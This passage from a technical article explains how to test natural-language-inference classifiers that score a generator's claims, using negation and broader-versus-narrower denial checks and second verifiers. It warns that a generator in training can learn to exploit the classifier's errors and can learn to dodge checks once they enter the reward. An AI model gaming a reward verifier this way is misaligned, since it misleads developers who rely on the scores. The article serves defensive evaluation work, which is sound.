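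Some failures will be false alarms. With a source like the corrected news report about the bridge, a metric that keeps the best passage score can give a sum near 2 even with a perfect classifier. Running the check on one passage at a time separates this problem from the classifier's own errors. The program that writes the denials also makes mistakes. Rezaei and Blanco first tried GPT-4 and Llama 2, but the models kept changing other parts of the sentence so that its meaning stayed the same. Their rules for adding or removing "not" worked in 96 of 100 sentences. Newer language models may follow the instruction better, but someone should still read a sample of the pairs that fail.

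### Broader and narrower denials

The sum cannot reveal a classifier that infers in the wrong direction, because "no vaccines" and "no medicines" do not negate each other. A second check gives the classifier one source and two claims, only one of which follows from the source, and requires that claim to score higher. Keeping the source fixed matches how a generator earns its reward, which is by choosing among possible statements about the same text.

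| Source | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| "The firm recalled no vaccines" | "The firm recalled no flu vaccines" | "The firm recalled no medicines" |
| "Every vaccine passed the test" | "Every flu vaccine passed the test" | "Every medicine passed the test" |
| "The clinic closed without testing any vaccine" | "The clinic closed without testing any flu vaccine" | "The clinic closed without testing any medicine" |
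| "The firm recalled some vaccines" | "The firm recalled some medicines" | "The firm recalled some flu vaccines" |
| "It is false that the firm recalled no vaccines" | "It is false that the firm recalled no medicines" | "It is false that the firm recalled no flu vaccines" |

The first three rows have downward contexts. The last two test whether a classifier has learned to reverse every inference, or every inference in a sentence with "no". Training RoBERTa on HELP had roughly that effect, and training DeBERTa on MoNLI left it unable to handle two negations over the same noun.

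The size of the difference matters as well as its sign. Scores of 0.95 for the supported claim and 0.93 for the unsupported one pass the check, but even with the weaker KL penalty, that difference changes the odds by a factor of only 1.2. A small bonus for confident or striking claims could outweigh it.

A variant of this check works on any text the generator writes, even if no one knows what the source supports. If a source entails one claim, it also entails everything that follows from that claim. The narrower denial "The firm recalled no vaccines" follows from "The firm recalled no medicines", so the classifier should score it at least as high. If the classifier gives the broad denial 0.90 and the narrow one 0.60, it has made an error whether or not the firm recalled anything.

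### Running the checks during training

Before training, the developer can run both checks on a large set of sources like those the generator will see. Repeating them later on the same sentences would reveal nothing new, because the classifier does not change while the generator learns. But the text it scores does change, because training moves the generator toward whatever earns a high reward, including sentences that the classifier misclassifies and that were too rare at the start to appear in a test set.

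The later checks should therefore use fresh samples of the generator's output, especially the highest-scoring texts. If a growing share of them fails, the generator is probably learning to exploit the error, much as undeserved credit grew during training with Mahmoud and colleagues' weak verifier. The developer also needs to count how many of the sources' denials appear in the summaries, since neither check detects findings the generator leaves out.

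Adding a penalty for failed checks to the reward would teach the generator to write sentences that pass, perhaps by avoiding the negation cues that the program recognizes. Some cues and sentence patterns should stay out of the reward so that they can still serve as a test.

A classifier that passes both checks gives consistent scores for the wordings tested, but those scores can still be wrong. A classifier that scored claims from general knowledge and ignored the source could give a claim 0.9, its denial 0.1 and every narrower denial a consistent score. The checks also cover only the negation cues the developer thought of, so a classifier that handles "no" may still fail on "hardly" or "refused to".

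### Why a second verifier may agree

Scoring the same texts with a second verifier is a safeguard only if the two make different mistakes. BERT trained on SNLI got 97.8% of MoNLI's negated pairs wrong, and the larger RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI got 94.7% wrong. At those error rates on a shared set of pairs, both would be wrong on at least 92.5%. A developer who kept only the claims on which they agreed would keep nearly all the errors. The two networks differ in size and training text, but crowdworkers wrote both sets of labelled pairs under similar instructions, and neither set contains many downward inferences.

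A verifier with a different origin is more useful, such as a program with hand-coded rules for "no" and "every", or a recent language model that receives the source and the claim as a written question. Language models differ in how well they do this. Doan and colleagues gave seven open models short statements about who did what, with and without "did not", and asked whether a claim was true, false or impossible to determine. Qwen3-8B was almost always right. When the source contained three statements, flipping the polarity of the relevant one changed its preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as flipping an irrelevant one. But four of the seven models scored below 60% when the claim described an event that the source did not mention. A verifier with that weakness would treat such claims as confirmed or denied.

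The statements in that experiment were simple and used proper names, so even Qwen3-8B's result is not evidence of how it handles broader and narrower denials. The second verifier has to go through the same two checks as the first, and where the two verifiers disagree, a person has to read the source.
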